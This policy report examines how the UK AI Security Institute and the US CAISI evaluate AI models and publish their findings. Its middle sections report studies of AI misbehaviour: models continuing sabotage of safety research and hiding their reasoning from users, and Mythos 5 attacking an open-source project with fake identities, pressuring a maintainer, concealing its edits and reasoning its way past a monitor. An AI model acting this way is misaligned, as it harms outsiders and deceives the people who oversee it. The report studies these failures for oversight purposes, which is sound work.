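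Gekker and colleagues also rank the study of "AI self-attacks" highly. In these, an advanced system attacks the computers that run it. Because the model is the adversary, security staff have to consider what it might do on its own initiative, which uplift and hijacking tests mostly leave out. They can estimate the damage a hostile model could do by instructing a model to attack and seeing how far it gets. Testing whether a model would attack without that instruction requires a separate experiment, which a security office has to decide to run.

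## Alignment research under a security name in the United Kingdom

In April 2026, staff at the UK institute published tests of whether AI models would sabotage safety research without being told to. In October they published an investigation into why Claude Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project. Ministers had told the institute to concentrate on weapons, hacking and crime, so these two studies are the best evidence so far that an office with a security mandate can do serious alignment work.

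### How loss of control became a security risk

The announcement of the new name on 14 February 2025 did not cover alignment. The government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, lists the threats from people who misuse AI and announces a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, but does not mention AI systems that act against their operators' wishes. The accompanying speech, *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, was largely about growth. Kyle rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists", though he added that Britain had to mitigate the risks to get the benefits.

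Ten days later, in a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that risks might also come from the models themselves, and presented this as preparing for tomorrow's security risks as well as today's. This made room for alignment work under a security mandate, because if a model that escapes human control is a security risk, then finding out whether a model would try to escape is security research.

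UK AISI's *Our Research Agenda* followed this logic in May 2025. It names six risk domains, and one of them, autonomous systems, includes AI "taking harmful action without meaningful human oversight". Loss of control therefore has the same standing as cyber misuse and crime. The criteria for choosing domains are slightly inconsistent. In one passage, a risk must either threaten national security or have the potential to cause severe and widespread harm, and in another it must do both. Under the first version, the institute can study a danger to the public that has no military or intelligence connection.

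Three teams worked on alignment. The autonomous systems team planned to measure whether models can get around controls and whether they tend to try. Measuring the second requires propensity evaluations, which the international network later left out of its guidance. The team also planned for models that hide bad behaviour by misbehaving too rarely for a small test to catch, by waiting until testing is probably over, or by recognising when they are being tested. To map the hazards, it used System-Theoretic Process Analysis, Nancy Leveson's method for identifying how accidents can happen even when every part works correctly.

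The control team assumes that a model may be misaligned. It builds close copies of AI developers' software and checks whether monitors catch a model that steals its own weights, leaks secrets, runs unauthorised copies or sabotages safety research.

The alignment team's work is furthest from ordinary security. The team began with honesty and looked for what it calls asymptotic guarantees, which are proofs that a model will have some property, such as telling the truth, if its training has converged. Researchers then need separate evidence that training converges. One proposed method is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other so that a human can judge questions too hard to judge alone. A known difficulty is that a dishonest debater can quickly construct an argument that an honest one would need exponentially long to refute. The institute lists research on this problem as a priority.

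### What the government put outside the scope

The press release states that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle told Parliament that his department dealt with these subjects elsewhere, through its work on AI assurance and a programme called the Fairness Innovation Challenge.

Despite the exclusion, the institute's agenda still includes a good deal of social research, covering overreliance on AI, labour market disruption, manipulation and people's emotional bonds with chatbots. Since the renaming, it has also published work on whether chatbots misinform voters. But a study of whether a model unfairly rejects job applicants from one ethnic group, for example, would fall outside the agenda.

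Such a model could well be misaligned, since most employers intend it to treat equally good applicants equally. The new scope therefore kept only part of alignment, broadly the failures that could become catastrophic, and left out some that already affect people's job prospects.

### Counting posts before and after

AISI's list of blog posts, which had 97 entries by late October 2026, gives a rough measure of continuity. This report counts a post as alignment-relevant if its title or one-line description concerns a model acting against people's intentions, a model hiding what it can do, or ways to oversee or contain such a model.

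| Period | Posts | Alignment-relevant | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 to the renaming | 25 | 1 | 4% |
| Rest of 2025 | 31 | 7 | 23% |
| January to October 2026 | 41 | 9 | 22% |

Including the posts on sycophancy and on whether chatbots admit to being AI would raise the later total from 16 to 18. With either total, alignment work became more visible after the institute dropped "safety" from its name. Three of the nine posts from 2026 stem from the Mythos 5 incident, so that year's count would have been somewhat lower without it.

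These figures don't show that the new name helped. Many of the early posts were progress reports and announcements from a new organisation, and the AI agents of 2024 gave researchers fewer chances to observe misbehaviour. The number of blog posts is also a poor measure of effort, because a grant announcement counts as much as a year's research.

The list probably also overstates alignment's share of the institute's work, because theory about honest AI is much easier to publish than more sensitive research. The agenda says the institute can't publish all its methods and objectives because the work is sensitive, and it leaves out the details of dual-use science, which includes the chemistry and biology most relevant to weapons.

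The single early post may be the most informative, because it shows that the institute was already planning work on loss of control and autonomy before Kyle gave that work a security justification. In August 2024, six months before the renaming, the institute announced a series of projects on these two topics. The projects would develop safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting.

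### Money, people and grants

UK AISI's *About* page lists a budget of £66 million per financial year, more than 100 technical staff, and priority access to over £1.5 billion of public computing resources. The institute can also test leading models before release through voluntary collaboration with their developers.

The AI Security Institute's main grant programme for alignment is the Alignment Project. In February 2026 the institute announced the first 60 funded projects and said that new partners had brought total funding to £27 million. The money comes from a coalition, so the total doesn't show how much the British government alone is willing to spend. *The UK's AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025), from the technology trade body techUK, also describes a Challenge Fund that opened in March 2025 and supports research on human oversight and misuse.

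The leaders come from intelligence and AI research. Adam Beaumont, the interim director, was chief AI officer at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, previously ran teams at major AI laboratories and was lead author on the 2018 paper that proposed debate. Yoshua Bengio, who led the expert report that Kyle cited to Parliament, sits on the advisory board.

### Would a model sabotage safety research?

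A capability test measures what a model can do, but UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment*, published in November 2025, explained that an alignment test has to find out whether a model will misbehave when it has the opportunity. The institute chose safety research as the setting because AI companies increasingly use models for that work, and a model that quietly sabotaged it could make later models less safe.

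In *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, Kirk, Souly and colleagues tested four Claude models: Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and a pre-release version of Opus 4.7. UK AISI summarised the results in a post of the same name in April 2026. Each model acted as a research agent inside an AI company and carried out a whole task without human intervention. The 297 scenarios differed in the purpose and method of the research, and in whether it threatened the continued operation of the model doing it. AI graders searched the transcripts for sabotage, and people reviewed what the graders found.

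No model sabotaged the research unprompted. The graders flagged a few cases, but the human reviewers judged these to be grading errors. As with the 300 trials in the reliability example, 297 scenarios without sabotage can at best rule out rates above about 1%.

In the second test, the researchers had another model produce realistic records of an agent sabotaging research, cut each record off partway through, and gave it to the tested model as its own history. A well-behaved model would point out the damage and repair it.

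| Model | Sabotage when unprompted | Actively continued sabotage already under way |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | None | 7% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | None | 4% |
| Opus 4.6 | None | 3% |
| Opus 4.7 (pre-release) | None | 0% |

Mythos Preview was also more likely to hide what it was doing. When the history contained reasoning about sabotage and the model carried on, its private reasoning conflicted with what it showed the user in 65% of cases, compared with 5–8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The institute doesn't know what caused the difference.

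The continuation test is artificial because a model rarely inherits a history of sabotage, though it could if it took over another agent's work on a shared project. Nobody knows how well the test predicts whether a model will start sabotage itself.

A bigger problem with the clean result is that all four models, when asked, could reliably tell the institute's scenarios from real use. Since recognising a test undermines good results more than bad ones, the study gives better evidence of a fault in Mythos Preview than of good behaviour in the other models.

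Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 almost never refused to help with safety research, which is encouraging regardless of what the models suspected. Earlier models had often refused, which is a different kind of failure.

### The attack of July 2026

Three months later, a model under test attacked people outside the laboratory. The institute was comparing two cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an agent has to find a protected piece of data. UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, covers 122 runs by seven models. In ten of them, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the Mythos 5 cases occurred in nine of that model's 43 runs, or about one in five.

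In the worst run, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, an attempt to reach a target by tampering with software the target uses. It submitted malicious code to a public open-source project, researched the project's maintainers, and used several fake identities to press one of them to accept the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A human maintainer refused the change. The institute's security staff noticed traffic through the anonymity network Tor and stopped all the runs within about an hour. They found no evidence of resulting harm.

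The institute accepted part of the blame. It had deliberately left internet access on and the developers' cyber filters off, as it normally did in its cyber tests. It had not told the agents to avoid deceiving outsiders. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude wrongly that the task had no legitimate solution. But agents also went beyond what they were allowed to do in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

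UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) argues for investigating the model's reasons as well as restricting internet access and adding live monitoring, because people increasingly leave models to carry out long tasks without supervision. A security office could have stopped at those two measures, since they reduce the danger whatever the model's reasons were. Mythos 5 had called real people "personas", so the obvious innocent explanation was that it had mistaken them for characters in the exercise.

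### Replaying the attack

Järviniemi and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the information given to the model. When a long task fills an agent's working memory, its software replaces the history with a summary. The researchers summarized the history up to just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, edited the summary, and let the model continue from it for up to 50 turns. A simulator without internet access responded to the model, so no one outside was at risk. From the same starting point, they also asked the model directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

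Each edit added information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test, or that the model was on the real internet. After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope, but even after 16 edits it still attacked in every run the researchers observed.

They then added a section to the summary headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and the model attacked in 3 of 25 runs (12%, with a 95% interval from about 3% to 31%). Evidence about the target had changed the model's answers but not its actions, while a direct prohibition stopped most of the attacks. Developers can't rely on such prohibitions, because nobody can list in advance every act a model should avoid.

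The results suggest that the attacks were not an honest mistake. If Mythos 5 had attacked only because it believed the maintainer was simulated, strong evidence that the maintainer was real should have reduced the attacks. The researchers instead suspect "motivated reasoning", in which the model settles on whatever conclusion lets it finish the task. They identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification, and every instance they saw favoured the view that the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such files.

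Mythos 5 gave more of these justifications than less capable Claude models did, so poor reasoning ability doesn't explain them. They also make oversight harder. After a similar incident of its own, Anthropic found that its monitor would probably have missed the behaviour because the model's reasoning made it look acceptable.

Other models had the problem too. Six of the seven in the replay, all except Opus 5.5, often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The result depends partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

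### The same test in 100 scenarios

Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models on 100 simulated cyber challenges to find out whether the incident was a one-off. Each challenge began with a summary of failed attempts and offered a route through people who had nothing to do with the task.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason it gave for not going through with an attack |
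|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |

In the last two rows, GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, so a security office that counted only attacks would treat them alike. An alignment test adds information about why a model did not attack. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because the attack looked difficult, so an easier target or a more skilled model might produce a different result.

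The researchers can't tell how much of the fall from 60% for Mythos 5 to almost zero in later Claude models comes from better alignment and how much from better recognition of tests. Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs that it might be in an alignment test, far less often than its successors did. GPT-6 Astra's score is also difficult to interpret. It stated in 89% of runs that its tools were returning fabricated results, but its attacks still went beyond its instructions.

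The study is also limited to cyber challenges, and it relies heavily on what the models wrote about themselves, which may not reflect what caused their behaviour. The researchers had little information about how the models were trained, so their explanation that the training favoured finishing the task is only a guess, though a reasonable one.

### Critics of the renaming

*UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'*, in the trade publication Computing, interpreted the February 2025 change as a move towards US-style innovation without regulation. It expected the institute to drop bias, free speech and "the risks of AI" in favour of cybersecurity and crime. It was right about bias and free speech, but the agenda and the two studies have proved it wrong about AI risk in general.

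Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation often critical of the AI industry, raised a more serious objection. She saw the partnership with the defence laboratory as a move towards military and intelligence uses of AI. She considers current models too vulnerable for these uses, because attackers can exploit them and may be able to extract sensitive training data. She feared that such systems would be declared safe too early after superficial checks "under the banner of security", and she wanted evaluators insulated from partnerships with industry.

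The government replied that little had changed. Kyle said in the press release that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said the focus had been on security from the start. Judging by their titles and descriptions, none of the 25 earlier posts is about bias or free speech, which gives this claim some support. But it doesn't answer Khlaaf's question of whether the scrutiny would be independent and good enough for military use.

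She has a point about independence. The same press release announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using its Claude models in public services. The sabotage tests of April 2026 covered only Claude models and were part of a collaboration with Anthropic. The institute and Anthropic also shared findings during the Mythos 5 investigation. The institute still published results that embarrassed both Anthropic and itself, and it gave the evaluator METR the transcripts for a separate review. That is good evidence against a whitewash in this case, but the institute still depends on access that a company can withdraw.

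Outsiders can't settle the question about defence. According to Kyle's letter, the institute works with the defence laboratory on the dual-use scientific capabilities of AI, the only domain whose details are withheld from the agenda. The public record would look much the same whether the checks in that domain were superficial or thorough.

### Why did alignment work survive in Britain?

Four explanations fit the British case: the wording of the mandate, the money, the staff, and a government that never objected.

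Kyle's wording is the weakest of these explanations for how the work began, because the institute was planning research on loss of control before he mentioned risks from the models. His statement may still have protected that research, since staff could cite a minister when they wrote the agenda. But such wording doesn't guarantee a programme, as the American AI Action Plan also calls for research on control and interpretability.

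Funding probably mattered more, because £66 million a year lets the institute employ separate teams for cyber misuse, control and alignment. In the effort model above, this means the named and unnamed tasks compete less for the same people. But funding doesn't explain why the institute chose to study alignment, since a well-funded security office could have run more cyber tests instead.

The staff better explain why the institute studies alignment. Irving, who had already done research on debate, had joined by October 2024, and debate is central to the 2025 agenda. People who already cared about the problem wrote the plan, and the institute had the funds to carry it out.

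All of this depended on ministers allowing it. Kyle excluded two subjects by name, and alignment was not one of them. Most plausibly, the staff chose the work, the budget allowed it to grow, and the wording gave it a respectable justification.

Britain alone can't confirm this account, because all four conditions were present there at once. A change in just one of them would be more informative, such as a deep budget cut that left the same people in charge. A change of department might also be informative. GOV.UK lists the institute under the Cabinet Office, although the institute's own site still places it in the science department that Kyle ran. If new ministers wanted to close the alignment teams while the money, the staff and the published agenda stayed the same, the outcome would show how much those three conditions can protect alignment research.

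## What changed in the US center's targets, wording and publication

The US center has much less money than its British counterpart and has had no permanent director since July 2026. It still tests AI models and publishes some of the results. Its recent public reports are about Chinese models and contain little about whether any model, Chinese or American, does what people intend.

Mission drift is a gradual change in what a body works on, away from the purpose that justified setting it up. Lutnick's statement of June 2025 was not drift in this sense, because he announced the center's new tasks and anyone could dispute them. Drift comes from smaller decisions that nobody has to defend as a change of purpose. A testing office can drift in four ways:

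- wording: staff and partners stop using certain terms, and perhaps stop asking the questions behind them
- targets: the office tests different models, or tests them for different things
- publication: it keeps testing but tells outsiders less
- control: someone new decides what it tests and who hears the results

Outsiders may miss the center's other changes if it stops publishing results. If it publishes nothing about how an unreleased American model behaved, they can't tell whether the center tested the model for deception and withheld the result or never ran the test.

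### Terms that NIST took out of an agreement

In 2025 NIST sent new instructions to outside scientists who worked with the center, then called the AI Safety Institute. EMEA Tribune's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*, a reprint of a Wired article, reports that NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members and added a request to prioritise "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness".

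The passages quoted from the agreement show that NIST changed what it asked its partners to contribute, but not that it banned safety research. They don't forbid a university to study safety or use the word, and the agreement was with outside organisations, not the center's own evaluators. However, a partner who wanted to work on safety could no longer cite a line in the agreement asking for it.

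NIST removed some tasks as well as wording from the agreement. The old version mentioned tools "for authenticating content and tracking its provenance" and for "labeling synthetic content", and the new one did not. These tasks help people recognise fakes, so dropping them changed the substance of the work more than dropping the phrase "responsible AI" did. Some legislators apparently want to restore part of this work. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) lists a bill, approved by the committee in June, that directs NIST to support research and standards for determining the origin of digital content.

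NIST's public descriptions of its agreements with AI developers changed similarly. In August 2024, NIST announced that Anthropic and OpenAI would work with the center on evaluating "capabilities and safety risks", and that the center planned to suggest safety improvements to their models. The title of its May 2026 announcement about Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI refers to "national security testing".

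It is hard to tell how the new wording affected the partners' research, because there is no good record of the consortium's earlier work to compare with its later work. FedScoop reported in 2026 that the consortium's work had been unclear since it began in 2024, when it still had "safety" in its name.

The center has also written about alignment failures without using the word "alignment". In October 2026 it published the guidance *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* with the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks. The guidance covers incidents in which AI systems "do not act as intended or authorized". It defines an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's limits on the task or the operator's means of human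 oversight. An action is uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it.

That definition excludes the hijacked agents that security testers usually study and keeps the cases that interest alignment researchers. Mythos 5's attack on an open-source project would probably qualify. The ten voluntary practices cover preparing for incidents, detecting them, responding, recovering and reporting. A developer could follow all ten without measuring how likely its model is to cause an incident. But the guidance is good evidence that a change of vocabulary did not put the subject off limits.

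### Five public evaluations of Chinese models

The AI Action Plan directs the center to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models, and the center has done so regularly.

| Published | Model | What the center tested | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | Capability, cost, security and censorship | Behind the best US models in almost every test |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Capability and censorship | Modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1 |
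| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Capability and cost | About eight months behind the best US models |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Capability, agent hijacking and safeguards | Similar overall to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 (with the UK institute) | Cyber capability | Well below the best US models |

For the first of these, the center compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, some of them private. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow malicious instructions. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. When given a common jailbreak (a prompt meant to bypass a model's safeguards), R1-0528 answered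 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Lutnick said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind".

Lutnick had an obvious interest in this result, so the method deserves a close look. Choosing DeepSeek's most secure model made the security comparison more favorable to DeepSeek. CAISI also reports results that don't favor American models. Kimi K2 Thinking scored 93.1% on a set of 58 mathematics competition problems, slightly above GPT-5's 91.8%, though the gap is smaller than one problem. On the Cybench hacking puzzles, Kimi scored 40.0% and GPT-5 scored 73.5%.

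The censorship test measures how often a model's answers agree with Chinese Communist Party talking points. Kimi K2 Thinking's answers did so about 26% of the time in Chinese and 7% in English. This test is one of the center's published measures closest to alignment, because it concerns whose views a model passes on to its user. In principle, an evaluator could use the same method to check whether an American model favours its developer's commercial interests.

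The May 2026 report on DeepSeek V4 Pro goes furthest in combining many scores into one. CAISI (2026) used item response theory, a method from educational testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. CAISI's equation has much the same form as the one in NIST AI 800-3. CAISI fitted it to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks and converted the models' capabilities to a scale on which each 200-point increase multiplies the odds of success by about three. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999. So on a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time (odds of 1 to 1), Opus 4.6 would succeed about three-quarters of the time (3 to 1).

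The "eight months behind" figure comes from comparing such scores with the dates when American models reached similar ones. The figure would change with a different choice of benchmarks, but CAISI had committed to its set before it saw the results, so it could not use them to pick the tests on which DeepSeek looked worst.

### What these reports leave unmeasured

None of the five evaluations reports whether a model deceives its user, tries to cheat or undermines oversight when nobody is attacking it. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) defines its scope as capabilities, security and safeguards. The security section covers hijacking, and the safeguards section covers whether the model refuses dangerous requests. A model could do well on both and still behave as Mythos 5 does when it gets stuck on a task.

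The reports include American models only for comparison. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, for instance, Claude Mythos Preview scored 57.2% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, while GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%. The American models ran on this test with their outer safeguards switched off. These scores are useful public figures on American capabilities, but the center gave the American models only the tests it had chosen for a report on a Chinese model.

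The most alarming failures of summer 2026 involved American models. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Taylor (2026) cites disclosures that systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each hacked third parties during testing. Taylor, who set up the center and now runs an AI company, argues for public, standardised tests of powerful systems. A ranking of Chinese and American models by skill might have shown that these systems could carry out such attacks, but not that they would do so without instructions.

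Chinese models have one big advantage for research, which is that their developers release the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The center can download them and run the models on its own servers without anyone's permission, and other laboratories can do the same to check the results. An evaluator could therefore develop a test for deception on GLM-5.2 and publish it for others to try on American models. The public reports show no sign that the center has done this.

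The center may have tested American models for deception in private. NIST announced in May 2026 that the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, but these were not necessarily public. By then the center had published three of the reports in the table, and NIST's list of the center's news also includes a joint pre-deployment test with the UK institute from before the renaming. NIST didn't define what counts as one evaluation, but even counting every newly tested model in the three reports separately gives only about a dozen. Most of the center's evaluations were therefore probably not public even before the White House changed anything in June.

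### The June order and the reported halt

Accounts of what happened to the center in 2026 come partly from the public record and partly from anonymous sources.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| April | The center's director leaves within days and Chris Fall takes over | Public record |
| 2 June | Executive order sets up classified benchmarking | Published order |
| 9 June | The press reports an order to pause public reports on models | Unnamed sources |
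| July | Fall resigns | Public record |
| 17 and 23 July | The center publishes on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 | NIST's website |
| 3 August | The White House finishes a testing framework but doesn't release it | White House announcement |
| Autumn | A White House office withholds documents about the framework | Its letter to a nonprofit |
| November | The press reports that staff now answer informally to a White House office | Two unnamed former officials |

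The June order gives the main role in cyber testing to other agencies. A letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) quotes the order's instruction to the Treasury Secretary and the heads of the NSA and CISA to "develop and maintain a classified benchmarking process" for the cyber capabilities of advanced models. These officials also decide when a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model", and the NSA's director decides when to share assessments with developers and researchers. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) says that the NSA alone sets that threshold. In both accounts, neither the center nor the Commerce Department sets it.

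A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the center to pause its public reports on AI models while the government put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story, which named Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, as one of the officials. The center was to keep testing models internally. Some officials reportedly thought that, under the order, a new group would do work the center was already doing. A White House spokeswoman told the Journal only that many agencies contribute to the president's AI agenda.

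No written instruction has become public. Ted Budd's letter describes the halt as reported and cites the Journal, so it isn't independent confirmation. According to ABC News, Congress was asking in August about the missing reports, which suggests legislators had noticed a real change.

If the center did halt publication, the halt either ended early or never applied to Chinese models, which the Action Plan directs the center to write about. CAISI (2026) released its GLM-5.2 assessment on 17 July, five weeks after the Journal's story, and its report on Kimi K3 followed within a week. Both came out before the White House announced its framework on 3 August. NIST's list also has an entry on GLM-5.3, which its developer released in mid-August. The center still publishes on Chinese models and on methods, and NIST issued its draft guide to measuring uplift in late November, so the Associated Press's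 November statement that the center "has stopped publishing its research" is too broad. However, the center does not appear to have published an evaluation devoted to an American model since June.

The new testing framework is even less open. Wang (2026) reports in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House disclosed neither the framework nor its metrics, and did not announce when companies would start using it. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for records and reached an agreement with the government in September. Cairncross's office then declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the framework covers anything besides cyber capability, such as a model's tendency to act without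 instructions.

### The case for secrecy

The government has serious reasons to keep some test results private. According to Klare, Claude Mythos proved very good at finding flaws in existing software, a skill that would also help someone break into a power grid or a bank. If the government found in pre-release testing that such a model could break into a widely used program, attackers could learn from a public report where to look before anyone had repaired the flaw. The June order allows up to 30 days of voluntary testing before a model's wider release, according to Gizmodo. Officials could use that time to warn the owners of critical systems.

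A detailed account of how testers got around a model's safeguards would be dangerous for similar reasons. Developers might also share less with the center if they expected rivals to read about what they had shared.

These arguments support withholding technical details, and sometimes delaying a whole report until someone fixes the problem. They are much weaker for withholding results about cheating or deception. An attacker gains almost nothing from learning that a model tries to cheat in 5% of its runs, but a hospital choosing an agent would want to know. As reported, the halt applied to public reports on models in general, so it covered findings that were safe to publish along with dangerous ones.

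The center's own reports also show that some findings about cyber risk can be published. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop attacks, and that the model completed a simulated attack on a small corporate network in one of ten attempts. The report gave scores, settings and limitations but no working attack. Publishing this gave away little, because anyone would soon be able to download Kimi K3 and test it, whereas the same disclosure about an unreleased American model would reveal more.

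### Hidden questions and hidden results

Secrecy about test questions usually improves a test, which is why NIST's AITE programme keeps its data private. The DeepSeek V4 evaluation shows how much hidden questions can matter. By the developer's own figures, V4 was about as good as models released two months earlier, while CAISI put it eight months behind. Two of CAISI's software tests make the contrast clearer:

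| Test | Questions | DeepSeek V4 | Opus 4.6 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs) | Public | 74% | 79% | 5 points |
| PortBench (rewriting tools in another programming language) | Private | 44% | 60% | 16 points |

The wider gap on PortBench is consistent with DeepSeek having tuned its model to well-known benchmarks. But PortBench is also a different and harder task, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from hiding the questions.

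Secrecy about methods and results is harmful because small choices in a test can change the score. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics with a prompt supplied by the developer, and the scores were 5–10% lower without it. CAISI also notes that its scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than those of other evaluators, probably because of differences in instructions, software and limits on how much text a model may process. Readers can allow for this only because CAISI and the other evaluators published their results.

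The center published slightly different ExploitBench scores for GLM-5.2 less than a week apart. The GLM-5.2 assessment gave 21.4%, with a stated margin of 0.9 points, and the later Kimi K3 assessment gave 24%. The difference is nearly three times the margin, and the later assessment doesn't explain it. A change of settings could be the reason, and the discrepancy doesn't affect the ranking. Anyone can notice the discrepancy and ask the center about it because both scores are public, which outsiders couldn't do if the scores were classified.

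A testing office can keep its questions private and publish the rest. CAISI largely did this for PortBench, publishing the score, scoring method and computing budget but not the tasks. It also first reproduced some of the developers' published results to check that it was running the models correctly. For a classified benchmark, the NSA could let a second laboratory with security clearance repeat the tests. The British and American institutes already run some cyber tests together. Allied governments could therefore catch each other's errors in secret, but universities, most buyers and the public would have to trust the results without checking them.

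The NSA may also prefer that a weakness stay unknown, as the random number generator affair suggested. There is no evidence that the NSA has suppressed a finding about an AI model, but outsiders would be unlikely to find out if it had.

### Who directs the center?

Chris Fall resigned in July 2026 after about three months as director, leaving the center without a permanent head (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Nobody gave a reason (Collins, 2026, *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned*). The resignation came within weeks of the order to stop publishing, but any connection between them would be a guess. In November the head of NIST was still also serving as acting director.

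That arrangement has some merit, because the head of NIST runs a large laboratory with a long tradition of publishing measurements and may be harder to push aside than a newly hired director. But someone responsible for all of NIST has little time for an office with $10 million a year, and an acting director is in a weak position to defend a controversial test.

The Associated Press's account of informal reporting to a White House office comes from two former officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center but said that Trump had set up a "Super Intelligence Force".

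Critics fear that political appointees could change or bury results to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group, told the Associated Press that she hoped for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" in such institutions. Others think being closer to the president could give the center more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could happen, since a White House that relies on the center's findings has reason to fund them and to control when the center publishes them.

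The informality of the arrangement is a bigger problem than the center's closeness to the White House. In the AD-X2 dispute, senators could question the Commerce Secretary in public, but a suggestion made to staff by telephone may leave no record for Congress to request or a court to review. If the White House needs the center's results quickly, it could put the arrangement in writing and state that the center's staff decide what the results are. The White House would give up very little, and the center could brief the president without giving the president's staff a say in the findings.

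OpenAI has also asked policymakers to strengthen the center and give it more money. Companies rarely lobby for their own examiners. OpenAI may be doing so because it values competent testing, or because it prefers a voluntary examiner to a regulator with legal powers, so its support is weak evidence about how demanding the tests are.

### Three proposals against drift

Senator Budd, a Republican, wants the center to keep publishing. A House committee wants to write the center into law. The Federation of American Scientists wants accredited private auditors to do much of the testing. Each proposal would protect against some forms of drift more than others.

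| | Wording | Targets | Publication | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budd's letter | No protection | No protection | Asks for it, but can't require it | Asks that the center keep its role |
| House bill | Puts "security" in the name | More money for tests | None from legal status alone | Makes the center harder to close |
| Clearinghouse | Standards written for auditors | American models, if developers opt in | Depends on its rules | Developers don't choose their auditors |

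In a letter on 26 June, Budd asked Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to let the center's research be published "to the extent possible". That wording makes it easy for an official to withhold a report by deciding that publishing it isn't possible. Budd based his request partly on the center's reports on Chinese models, which he values because they help American companies avoid unsafe products. The center has published at least two more such reports since then, so the White House could claim to have granted the request without releasing anything on an American model. The letter is still evidence that a senator from the president's own party objects to the secrecy.

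The House bill would go further because a law binds later officials. The Science Committee approved it unanimously on 25 June. It would rename the office the Center for AI Security and Innovation and authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, twice what Congress provided for 2026. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that sum "insufficient" for the center's responsibilities and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it after conceding that nobody yet knew the right figure. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also favoured more money but did not want to endanger the bill. Obernolte withdrew a second amendment to remove a limit on how many technical experts the center could hire.

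An authorisation only permits spending, and appropriators decide each year how much to provide. The administration requested $28.0 million for 2027, more than the amount in the bill. Legal status would stop a Secretary from closing the center at will. It would not by itself protect a director from dismissal or require anyone to publish results, though Congress could add both provisions to the bill.

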